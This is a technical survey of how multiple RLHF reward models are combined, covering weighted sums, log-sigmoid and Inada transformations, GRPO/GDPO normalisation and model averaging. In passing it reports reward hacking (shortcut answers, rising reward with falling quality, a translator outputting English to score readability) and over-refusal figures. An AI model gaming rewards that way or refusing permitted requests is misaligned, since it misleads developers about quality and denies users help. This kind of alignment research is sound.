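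Let **1** be the vector whose entries are all 1. Monotonicity implies that −**1** is not in P, so a hyperplane through the origin separates it from P. This means that there are weights w with w·d ≥ 0 for every d in P, and with w·**1** > 0. Now suppose that some d has w·d ≥ 0 but is not in P. Then 0 ≻ d and, by continuity, 0 ≻ d + ε**1** for some small positive ε. The vector −(d + ε**1**) is therefore in P, which requires w·(d + ε**1**) ≤ 0. But w·d is at least zero and w·**1** is positive, so this is impossible. Hence

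a ≽ b exactly when w·a ≥ w·b.

No weight is negative, because monotonicity puts every vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere in P.

This way of reasoning comes from social choice theory. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1976) considers a planner who ranks social alternatives using individual utility functions. It compares sets of axioms that differ mainly in the information available to the planner. When the zero points of the utilities carry no information, the ranking must ignore them, just as it must ignore a prompt's arbitrary constants here. If the ranking must also treat all components symmetrically, the weights are equal and the result is the classical utilitarian sum. A developer need not require this symmetry.

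So far the argument ranks only single responses, and the cube of the weighted sum would rank them in the same order. Training compares averages, for which the cube and the sum can disagree. Suppose, then, that the developer values a policy by the average of some continuous function F of the score vector. Take two equally common prompts. One policy earns scores a on the first prompt and b on the second, and another earns b on the first and a on the second. The two policies tie. Now add constants c to all the scores on the first prompt only. The comparison data fit equally well, so the policies should still tie:

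F(a + c) + F(b) = F(b + c) + F(a).

Rearranging gives F(a + c) − F(a) = F(b + c) − F(b), so adding c changes F by the same amount from any starting point. A continuous function with this property for all a, b and c is a weighted sum plus a constant. Someone who has only comparison data and evaluates policies by averaging a function of the scores therefore has a reason to train on the weighted sum.

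### What the argument assumes about scale

The argument depends on the scores having no meaningful zero point, but developers can often supply one. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, such as a standard refusal. This cancels the arbitrary constant, so a developer can treat responses that score below the reference differently from those that score above it. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only rankings based solely on the scores of the two responses being compared.

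Some scores have no arbitrary constant, such as those from DeepSeek-AI's safety model, which was trained on absolute labels, and from OpenAI's, which measures compliance with a fixed policy. The argument gives no reason to add these scores.

Even if the scores have no zero point, the developer has to assume that equal differences in score have equal value. Those differences depend on the assumed distribution of annotators' errors. Suppose 99% of annotators find response A more helpful than B, while 73% find B more harmless than A. Suppose also that a 73% preference counts as one point on either objective, and that harmlessness has four times the weight of helpfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A leads by 4.6 points on helpfulness and B leads by 4 weighted points on harmlessness, so A has the higher total. Under the normal model, A leads by only 3.8 points on helpfulness, so B has the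 higher total. The invariance argument applies equally to both sets of scores, so it doesn't determine which set to add.

Like any use of fixed weights, the argument also needs the units of the scores to have a stable relative value. If the developer also required the ranking to stay the same when all the scores from one model double, one of the weights would have to be zero. With positive weights w₁ and w₂, a response that leads another by w₂ points on the first objective and trails by w₁ points on the second ties with it, and doubling the first model's scores breaks the tie. A developer who wants both objectives to count must therefore fix the relative size of their units. Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness cannot do this, because each unit reflects how consistently annotators judged that one objective.

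## Transforming scores before adding them

Because raw scores may not be vNM utilities, some researchers apply a nonlinear function to each one before adding the scores. Two such methods, designed for models that should be both helpful and harmless, give less weight to further gains on an objective once a response is good enough on it. A very high score on one objective then cannot easily make up for a failure on the other.

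### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues start with a single objective. Suppose that people judge each response either good or not good, and write P(good | x, y) for the probability that they judge response y to prompt x good. If a developer sampled many responses from the starting model and kept only the good ones, their distribution would be proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y). The method takes this as the goal of training, with an exponent that controls how strongly training favours good responses:

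π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

This matches the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty if the reward is u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

To define "good", Wang and colleagues choose a reference response for each prompt and count a response as good if it beats the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it does so with probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of the reference. The reward is therefore

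u = log σ( r − r_ref ).

This function's slope is close to one far below the reference, one half at the reference, and close to zero far above it. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, then with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

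With several objectives, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. The separate scores do not determine how often this happens, because a response that half of people find helpful and half find harmless could be both for half of them or for none. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on different objectives are statistically independent. The probability of being good on every objective is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

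u = log σ( r₁ − r₁,ref ) + … + log σ( rₙ − rₙ,ref ).

In their example, one response beats both references 90% of the time. Another beats the first reference 45% of the time and the second 99%.

| Chance of beating each reference | Raw scores relative to the references | Sum of raw scores | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 2.20 and 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | −0.20 and 4.60 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

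Training on the raw sum leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged, while training on the transformed sum with β = 1 multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8.

The independence assumption is doubtful because an annotator's judgements on both objectives may depend on who they imagine is asking. Suppose half the annotators imagine that a question about lock-picking comes from a locked-out tenant and judge the answer good on both objectives, while the other half imagine a burglar and judge it good on neither. The answer is good on both with probability 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25. The formula would therefore rank this answer below one with separate probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, which it scores at 0.27, even though the second answer's chance of being good on both cannot exceed 0.3.

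The assumption matters much less in Wang and colleagues' own example. No matter how the judgements are related, the probability of being good on both objectives is between 0.8 and 0.9 for the first response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second.

### Evidence for the log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on a public dataset from Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half the data to train two reward models with 220 million parameters each, and the other half to train the policy. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move it.

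They first trained policies on one objective at a time. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw reward, as judged by both a larger reward model and a separate language model. Policies trained on raw scores also exploited shortcuts, such as turning answers into lists or telling users to consult a therapist or a lawyer. The transformation made both shortcuts much less common.

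The researchers compared the transformed sum of the two objectives' scores with a weighted sum of the raw scores. They tried nine weights for the raw sum and reported the best results, which in PPO training came from a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness. A response counted as a success if it scored above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed sum did better both in PPO training and when the researchers skipped training and picked the response with the highest combined reward from up to 191 samples.

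The advantage already appeared in policies close to the starting model. There was little reward hacking in these policies, so Wang and colleagues attribute their advantage mainly to how the scores were combined. Further from the starting model, training on the raw sum led to reward hacking, and the gap widened.

The test is fair to the weighted sum in one respect, because the weights were tuned. But the measure counts only responses that pass both thresholds, which is close to what the transformed sum was designed to produce. A developer who cares about average helpfulness and average harmlessness might reach a different conclusion. The evaluation's reward model was also trained on the same preference dataset as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

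A later test by other researchers was less favourable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on a single reward for overall quality. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
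|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse that the raw score caused, but the resulting model was no better than the starting model on this measure. Reward hacking still occurred, with the reward rising while quality fell. Fu and colleagues proposed the sigmoid themselves, so they had an interest in its success.

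The third row suggests that much of the benefit may not require a nonlinear transformation. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear at any given moment, and shrinking the reward makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate without any transformation. Their experiment used only one reward, so it doesn't test whether the log-sigmoid is a good way to combine several.

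### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the shape of their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe someone for whom more of a good is always better, but each extra unit is worth less than the last. An extra unit is worth an enormous amount to someone who has almost nothing and almost nothing to someone who has plenty. The transformation, first published in January 2025, applies a similar idea to scores:

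T(r) = b·(r − τ) if r ≤ τ, and T(r) = ( (r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1 ) / (1 − γ) if r > τ.

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score. The penalty b is the slope below the threshold, and the curvature γ determines how quickly gains above it lose value. When γ = 1, the second expression becomes log(r − τ + 1). The transformation only loosely resembles the Inada conditions, since its slope below the threshold stays at b however bad the response is.

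Suppose a developer applies the transformation to harmlessness only, with τ = 0, b = 2 and γ = 1. One response scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 and −1. Both have a raw total of 1, but the transformed totals are −2 and 0, so the second, less harmful response ranks higher.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose these settings after trying 24 combinations on validation data. They used Gemma 2B for the policy and both reward models, and trained on the Anthropic dataset with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. They then used a larger Gemma model to compare the results with those of a model trained on the plain sum. The win rates below leave out ties.

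| Settings | Harmlessness win rate (ties) | Helpfulness win rate (ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected: b = 2, γ = 1 | 75% (55%) | 52% (19%) |
| No extra penalty: b = 1, γ = 1 | 88% (82%) | 7% (45%) |
| No curvature: b = 2, γ = 0 | 65% (52%) | 60% (16%) |

With ties included, the selected model won about 34% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%. Removing the extra penalty made the model evasive and much less helpful. This is surprising, because the remaining curvature only reduces the reward for harmlessness above the threshold, which should discourage evasion. Removing the curvature instead made the model slightly less harmless and slightly more helpful.

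Other results in the paper suggest that differences of this size can arise without any change in the goal. With b = 1 and γ = 0, the transformation only subtracts the constant τ from every score, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But when the researchers applied this to the helpfulness score with τ = −3, the resulting model beat the baseline 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, the same as the headline result. Chance variation between training runs could explain this, or the constant could have affected the early stages of training. The reported standard errors of about one percentage point cover only the comparisons between finished models and don't include variation between runs.

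The baseline was also easier to beat than Wang and colleagues', because it weighted both objectives equally and the researchers did not tune it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the Inada transformation is better than a well-chosen weighted sum.

### What the transformations change in Harsanyi's argument

Pareto indifference no longer holds for raw scores after either transformation. Suppose one policy's responses always score the same as the harmlessness reference, while another's score two points above or below it with equal probability. Both policies have the same average raw score, but after the log-sigmoid the first averages −0.69 and the second −1.13. Pareto indifference still holds for the transformed scores, since two policies with the same average transformed score on every objective have the same total.

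A developer who wants to defend the transformed sum with Harsanyi's theorem must therefore claim that the transformed scores are vNM utilities. That claim can be tested. In this example, it implies that someone who cares only about harmlessness should accept the gamble over the reference only if the better response is at least 72% likely. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested such choices.

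Both methods still add a separate term for each objective, so additive independence still holds. This conflicts with the aim of being good on every objective at once. Suppose half of one policy's responses have a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two objectives, and the other half have a 0.1 probability on each. A second policy's responses all have a 0.9 probability on one objective and 0.1 on the other, with each objective getting the 0.9 half the time. Under the assumption that being good on one objective is independent of being good on the other, the first policy's responses are good on both 41% of the time and the second's only 9%. But the log-sigmoid sum gives the two policies the same average reward.

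The logarithm causes this mismatch, and it appears in the derivation only because the KL penalty leads to an exponential formula. A developer who uses no KL penalty and wants as many responses as possible to be good on every objective would maximise the probability of that outcome rather than its logarithm. If the judgements are independent, that probability is a product of sigmoids, much like OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety.

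### Choosing the reference point

A curved function also needs a reference point where it bends. Comparison data can't supply that point because they leave an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. When training only for harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A canned refusal would set too low a standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the responses' scores, or the 75th when training on both objectives with PPO.

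Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one threshold for all prompts. This leaves the arbitrary constants in place, so changing the constant for one prompt could move many of its responses above the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than training on raw scores. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected.

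The reference also partly determines how much a score counts in the sum, as a weight does. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, response B scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the harmlessness reference is 0.

| Helpfulness reference | Transformed total of A | Transformed total of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.82 | −1.01 |
| −2 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

Lowering the helpfulness reference makes both responses helpful enough, so B wins on harmlessness. For this reason, Wang and colleagues adjusted the references instead of using weights. Developers may find it easier to decide whether an actual response is good enough than to choose an exchange rate between two scores. But a percentile of the starting model's responses is a relative standard, so it will be low if the starting model is weak.

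### Whether non-linear combinations make training unstable

Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that non-linear combinations consistently made PPO perform worse. PPO works with advantages, which estimate how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. It limits each update by clipping: once the new probability of an action has moved too far from the old one in the direction its advantage favours, the update gets no credit for moving it further. The researchers tried four combinations:

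- a smooth maximum (log-sum-exp) of the clipped training losses for each objective;
- advantages with an added term for the gap between the policy's predicted return and that of a better policy found earlier;
- weights that grow as an objective approaches its worst value, based on Nash bargaining;
- a hybrid that combines objectives non-linearly only where PPO is not clipping.

They argue that PPO's clipping limit suits a training signal proportional to the advantage, and that each of these methods breaks that proportionality. They give no figures for these trials, and they tested on control problems such as simulated walking robots, not on language models.

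Unlike the four methods, the log-sigmoid and Inada transformations apply a fixed function to the score of each finished response. They do this before training calculates any advantages, so the algorithm receives an ordinary single reward. Wang and colleagues trained successfully with PPO in this way, and Fu and colleagues found that keeping rewards within bounds made PPO more stable. In *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules, training on non-linear combinations of the rewards produced smooth improvement, while training on their arithmetic mean made the model worse than it was at the start. The comparison did not include a sum with tuned weights.

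Ambadkar and colleagues' results also suggest that a weighted sum can fail because of how the algorithm uses it. Their method keeps the weights fixed during each update but applies PPO's clipping to each objective separately before adding. Suppose an action has an advantage of 1 on one objective and −0.9 on the other, with equal weights. The combined advantage is 0.05, so once the action's probability has risen past the clipping limit, ordinary PPO makes no correction. Separate clipping still pushes the probability back down because the action harms the second objective. For a simulated humanoid that had to balance speed against energy use, adding after clipping raised the hypervolume, a measure of how much of the range of trade-offs the policies cover, from 150,000 to 376,000.

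A broader comparison on language models gives mixed results. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tests nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems, including a weighted sum and a smooth version of Tchebycheff scalarization. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under almost every method while the other two objectives improved. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the weighted sum was the only method under which some objectives improved while others got worse, although the model failed to learn at all under one other method.

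The paper also derives a condition that applies to any combined reward R. For a small training step of size η,

change in the average of rᵢ ≈ η · Cov( rᵢ, R ),

where the covariance is taken over the policy's current responses to each prompt and averaged over prompts. An objective improves if responses that score well on it also tend to have a high combined reward. A transformation can therefore help a neglected objective only if it makes this covariance larger. The nine methods did not include the log-sigmoid or Inada transformation, so this comparison leaves open whether either would have prevented the loss of accuracy.

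## Where the weights come from and whether they stay fixed

The sum needs weights whether a developer adds raw or transformed scores. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the same weights apply "regardless of state and policy", as Pitis puts it. For a language model, this means one set of weights for every prompt, every version of the policy and every stage of training.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a developer gives harmlessness a weight of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. If the policy changes so that harmlessness rises by a point on the first prompt and falls by a point on the second, average harmlessness stays the same but the weighted total falls. The developer then prefers the original policy even though the two policies tie on every objective, which violates Pareto indifference.

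The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights, and a weight has meaning only relative to the units of the scores. If retraining doubles every difference in a harmlessness model's scores, the developer has to halve that model's weight to keep the same goal.

### Setting the weights

The simplest method is trial and error. The developer trains models with several sets of weights and keeps the one that does best on whatever the developer measures. This resembles Harsanyi's setting because a policy is a lottery over responses. If a developer judges two models equally good overall, and one averages 0.4 points more on helpfulness while the other averages 0.2 points more on harmlessness, then harmlessness must have twice the weight of helpfulness. With n objectives, n − 1 independent ties like this determine all the weights up to a common factor.

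However, behaviour can be a poor guide to the weights, because it may barely change when they do. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. When the length weight was 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to the model maximising the easier reward whatever its weight, and recommend giving the length reward only to correct answers.

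The weights may have worked as intended. With a weight of w on length, a long attempt has a higher expected reward than a short one only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. Longer reasoning may raise that chance by 50 percentage points on only a few problems, and by 25 on more of them.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI fitted weights to rankings instead. They started with a reward model for helpfulness and added about 20 features of each response. Most of these were a language model's estimates of how likely a simple statement was to be true, such as that the response contains a short apology or criticises the user. The total reward was

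R = r_help + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where φ₁ to φ_N are the features. A written policy determined how responses should rank. When the model should refuse, for example, a brief and polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental refusal lower, and disallowed content last. The researchers generated four responses of different ranks for each of about 6,700 prompts, and chose the weights that minimised the average over ranked pairs of

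max( 0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better) ).

A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. The standard of correctness is therefore the company's policy. In a human evaluation, 97% of the resulting model's responses were free of disallowed content, and it answered 97% of the requests it should have answered. For a model trained on human safety rankings, 100% of responses were free of disallowed content, but it answered only 85% of the requests it should have answered. This comparison tests the whole method, not just the weights.

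Fitting the weights has the advantage of adapting them to the units of the helpfulness score, but rankings of single responses give only inequalities. If the helpfulness model scores a disallowed answer 3 points above a refusal, any penalty of 4 points or more fits the ranking perfectly. Suppose a change raises average helpfulness by 0.1 and adds a 1% risk of disallowed content. With a penalty of 4, the risk lowers the expected score by 0.04 and the change is worthwhile, but with a penalty of 400 it lowers the score by 4 and outweighs the gain. The rankings therefore don't determine the attitude to risk that Harsanyi's weights have to reflect.

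In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give less weight to rules with noisier ratings. They had a language model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as a rule against stereotyping people. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of responses with a given rating. Entropy is highest when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Ratings on rules with higher entropy less often favored the response that people had preferred, with a correlation of −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. The method makes each weight proportional to e^(−H/2), so a rule with one more unit of entropy than another gets about 61% as much weight.

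RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, as judged by human preference labels. On its safety tasks, the entropy weights scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. Li and colleagues also warn against searching for weights on the benchmark later used to evaluate them, because the test data would then influence the choice.

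Entropy is a questionable measure of reliability. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, though it can't distinguish better responses from worse ones. A rule that correctly rates half of all responses 0 and the other half 1 has the highest entropy possible with two ratings. Under the paper's theorem, training would give almost no weight to rules that fail to rate better responses higher, but such rules need not have high entropy. Reliability also differs from importance, since a rule against revealing private information may be hard to rate consistently and still matter a great deal.

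ENCORE at least computes its weights once and applies them to every prompt. An earlier method by some of the same researchers trains a network to select the relevant rules for each input, so the weights in effect change from prompt to prompt.

### Normalisation in GRPO and GDPO

Even if a developer fixes the weights, the training algorithm can change them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each total reward R into an advantage:

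A = ( R − mean of R in the group ) / ( standard deviation of R in the group ).

This keeps the order of the responses and the exchange rate between objectives on any one prompt, but it changes how much each prompt counts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the effect for a single reward that is either 0 or 1. An idealised form of GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the probability of success on a prompt, instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a prompt with a success rate of 1% or 99% as on one with a rate of 50%. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this function to p itself.

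When several rewards are added together, the one that varies most has the most influence on the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's standard deviation. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. One model trained with GRPO eventually wrote simple English instead of Japanese, and this scored 0.99 for Japanese readability.

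One solution is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. A language model judge chose the translations of a model trained this way over the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for a model trained with GRPO.

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the same separate normalisation, then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. The paper's main example has two responses to a prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one case the responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, and in another, 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, although the better response in the second case satisfies both objectives. Before this rescaling, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

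The paper reports better results with GDPO on most measures. These are for models with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Task and measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools: accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Calling software tools: correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME problems: accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME problems: answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |

Gains were smaller for larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few benchmarks. Other groups have since reported similar benefits. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to continuous scores for image captions and found that it beat GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training an image generator on only a learned preference score or only a checklist reward lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO improved both.

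These papers' explanation is less convincing than their results. Ye and colleagues object that GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same total, but it shouldn't distinguish them if the total represents the developer's goal. GRPO does lose information in the two-response example, but subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the difference, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO separates responses with reward pairs (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which GRPO treats alike. With equal weights, however, the two normalised rewards are opposites and cancel, so GDPO treats these responses alike too.

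The tool-calling experiment also tested GRPO without the division. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to standard GRPO's, but the model never learned the required format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, yet both had the same weight. A larger fixed weight on format might have solved the problem, but the experiment did not test one.

### The effective weights under GDPO

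GDPO's summed advantage, before the batch step, is

A = w₁·( r₁ − μ₁(x) ) / σ₁(x) + … + wₙ·( rₙ − μₙ(x) ) / σₙ(x),

where μᵢ(x) and σᵢ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of reward i over the responses sampled for prompt x. A one-point rise in rᵢ raises A by wᵢ/σᵢ(x), so this is the effective weight on objective i. The batch step multiplies all the effective weights by the same factor, which leaves their ratios unchanged. Take two invented prompts and nominal weights of 1 on both helpfulness and safety.

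| | Spread of helpfulness | Spread of safety | Effective weight on helpfulness | Effective weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A point of safety counts 20 times as much as a point of helpfulness on the first prompt, and half as much on the second. If the policy loses 0.1 points of safety on the first prompt and gains 0.1 on the second, average safety stays the same, but the weighted sum falls by 1 on the first prompt and rises by only 0.1 on the second. Pareto indifference fails, as it did for the developer who chose different weights for different prompts.

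The effective weights also depend on which other responses the policy produces. For example, response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and B scores 0 and 1. If the third response in the group scores 1 and 0.5, A and B have equal advantages. If it scores 1 and −5 instead, the spread of safety scores grows from 0.5 to about 3.2, so safety counts for less in the choice between A and B, and A's advantage is much higher than B's. The weights also change over time, because as training makes responses more alike in safety, the spread shrinks and each point of safety counts for more.

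Unlike a sum with fixed weights, GDPO does not depend on the units of the reward models. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive number does not change the order of their separately normalised advantages.

Separate normalisation may still help learning. If every prompt has a response that does well on all the objectives, any positive weights eventually lead the model to it, and the effective weights only affect how fast it gets there. For example, a tool call can be both correct and in the correct format. Liu and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that GDPO speeds up learning when the objectives are compatible. They are weaker evidence about helpfulness and safety, because these sometimes conflict, and the effective weights then determine the compromise.

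Normalisation can even bring the weights closer to what the theorem requires, because dividing by the spread can correct for annotators who judge harmlessness less consistently on some kinds of prompt than on others. This works only if the true variation in harmlessness is the same on all these kinds of prompt, and often it isn't. If all the sampled responses are almost equally safe, the spread may be mostly error in the reward model, and dividing by it scales that error up to the size of a normal training signal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to add a small constant to the standard deviation. This helps only when the spread is not much larger than the constant.

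A developer who wants comparable units and fixed weights could instead measure each reward's spread once, over all prompts before training, and divide the reward by that spread throughout training. This would keep the trade-off rate between objectives constant, but a reward could still have little influence on prompts where it barely varies.

Some developers also change the weights deliberately. Chen and colleagues train a model to answer questions about images by first writing down the relevant facts as a graph. Early in training, all the weight is on the rewards for answering with the image in view. It then shifts gradually to the rewards for answering from the graph alone, until they have all of it. Trained this way with GDPO, the model was about 2% more accurate on average than with GRPO. If each set of weights represented a goal, the goal would change throughout training. The schedule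 is easier to defend as a teaching method, in which only the final weights represent the goal. (Other methods leave the choice of weights to users after training.)

### Objectives with different discount rates

A developer may be unable to keep the weights fixed, even with good reasons to do so, if the objectives value future rewards differently. In reinforcement learning, a reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so future rewards count for less when γ is lower. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.9. Both objectives have a weight of 1.

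| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same table applies, so playing one more day looks best again. Someone who reconsiders every day with the same weights plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

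Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference, and adds dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's own. Write Vᵢ for the value of objective i from now on, and Vᵢ′ for its value from the next step on. Then Vᵢ = Rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ′, where Rᵢ is the immediate reward. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, leaving out the constant. The part that concerns the future is

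w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′.

If the weights are the same at the next step and preferences are consistent, w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′ must equal γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′) for some combined discount factor γ. Because V₁′ and V₂′ can vary separately, w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. If neither weight is zero, the discount factors must be equal. So no rule with fixed weights can meet all the conditions when the objectives have different discount factors.

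He fixes this by multiplying each weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Always working is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned. The system only has to track one extra number per objective. From the first day's perspective, the weights have not changed, and the updates keep later choices consistent with the plan made that day.

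The result does not affect most training on single responses, where every reward model scores the finished response at the same time. It can matter for an AI agent that works through a task over many steps, with one reward for quick progress and another for code that is easy to maintain later. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99, the ratio between the two weights should change by a factor of about 1.5 over 10 steps and about 60 over 100. An agent that kept its original weights could keep postponing maintenance. Using one discount factor for all rewards avoids the inconsistency, but then delayed rewards must lose value at the same rate for every objective.

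The updated weights also have a drawback, which is that the preferences at the start of a task determine everything that follows. Pitis suggests mixing in some of the current weights at each step, so that the influence of the original ones gradually fades. This may make little difference for a coding task that ends within a day, but without it, an assistant that works for the same person for years would keep acting on priorities the person no longer has.

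## Interpolating separately trained models

A developer who trains on a weighted sum has to train again whenever the weights change. The alternative is to train one model for each reward and combine the finished models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, do this by averaging parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. They train one copy of the same starting model on each reward, which gives parameters θ₁ to θₙ, and then build a single network with parameters

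θ = λ₁·θ₁ + … + λₙ·θₙ,

where the coefficients λ₁ to λₙ are non-negative and add up to one. The developer tries several sets of coefficients and keeps the best. Two rewards take two training runs, however many compromises the developer tries, and the averaged network costs no more to run than either original.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps all the models separate and combines their predictions during generation. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The method raises each probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results for each token and picks the token with the highest product. A third option is to choose one model at random for each prompt and use it for the whole response.

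### The geometric mean of the policies

The second method comes from a short derivation. Suppose that every model starts from the same π₀, trains with the same penalty β and reaches its optimum. The exponential formula for the best policy then gives, for reward i,

πᵢ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( rᵢ(x, y) / β ) / Zᵢ(x),

where Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising each policy to the power wᵢ and multiplying gives

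π₁^w₁ × … × πₙ^wₙ, which is proportional to π₀^(w₁ + … + wₙ) · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / β ).

If the weights add up to one, the right-hand side is π₀ · exp(R/β), which is proportional to the best policy for the weighted sum R. The weighted geometric mean of the single-reward policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, is therefore the same policy that optimal training on R would produce.

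The weights must add up to 1 here, which was only a convention before. If they add up to s instead, the developer must also multiply by π₀^(1 − s). If model i was trained with its own penalty βᵢ, its reward enters the exponent as wᵢrᵢ/βᵢ, so a model trained with half the penalty counts twice as much.

Suppose the starting model gives three responses equal probability, β is 1 and the two rewards have equal weight.

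| Response | Score 1 | Score 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric mean | Random choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

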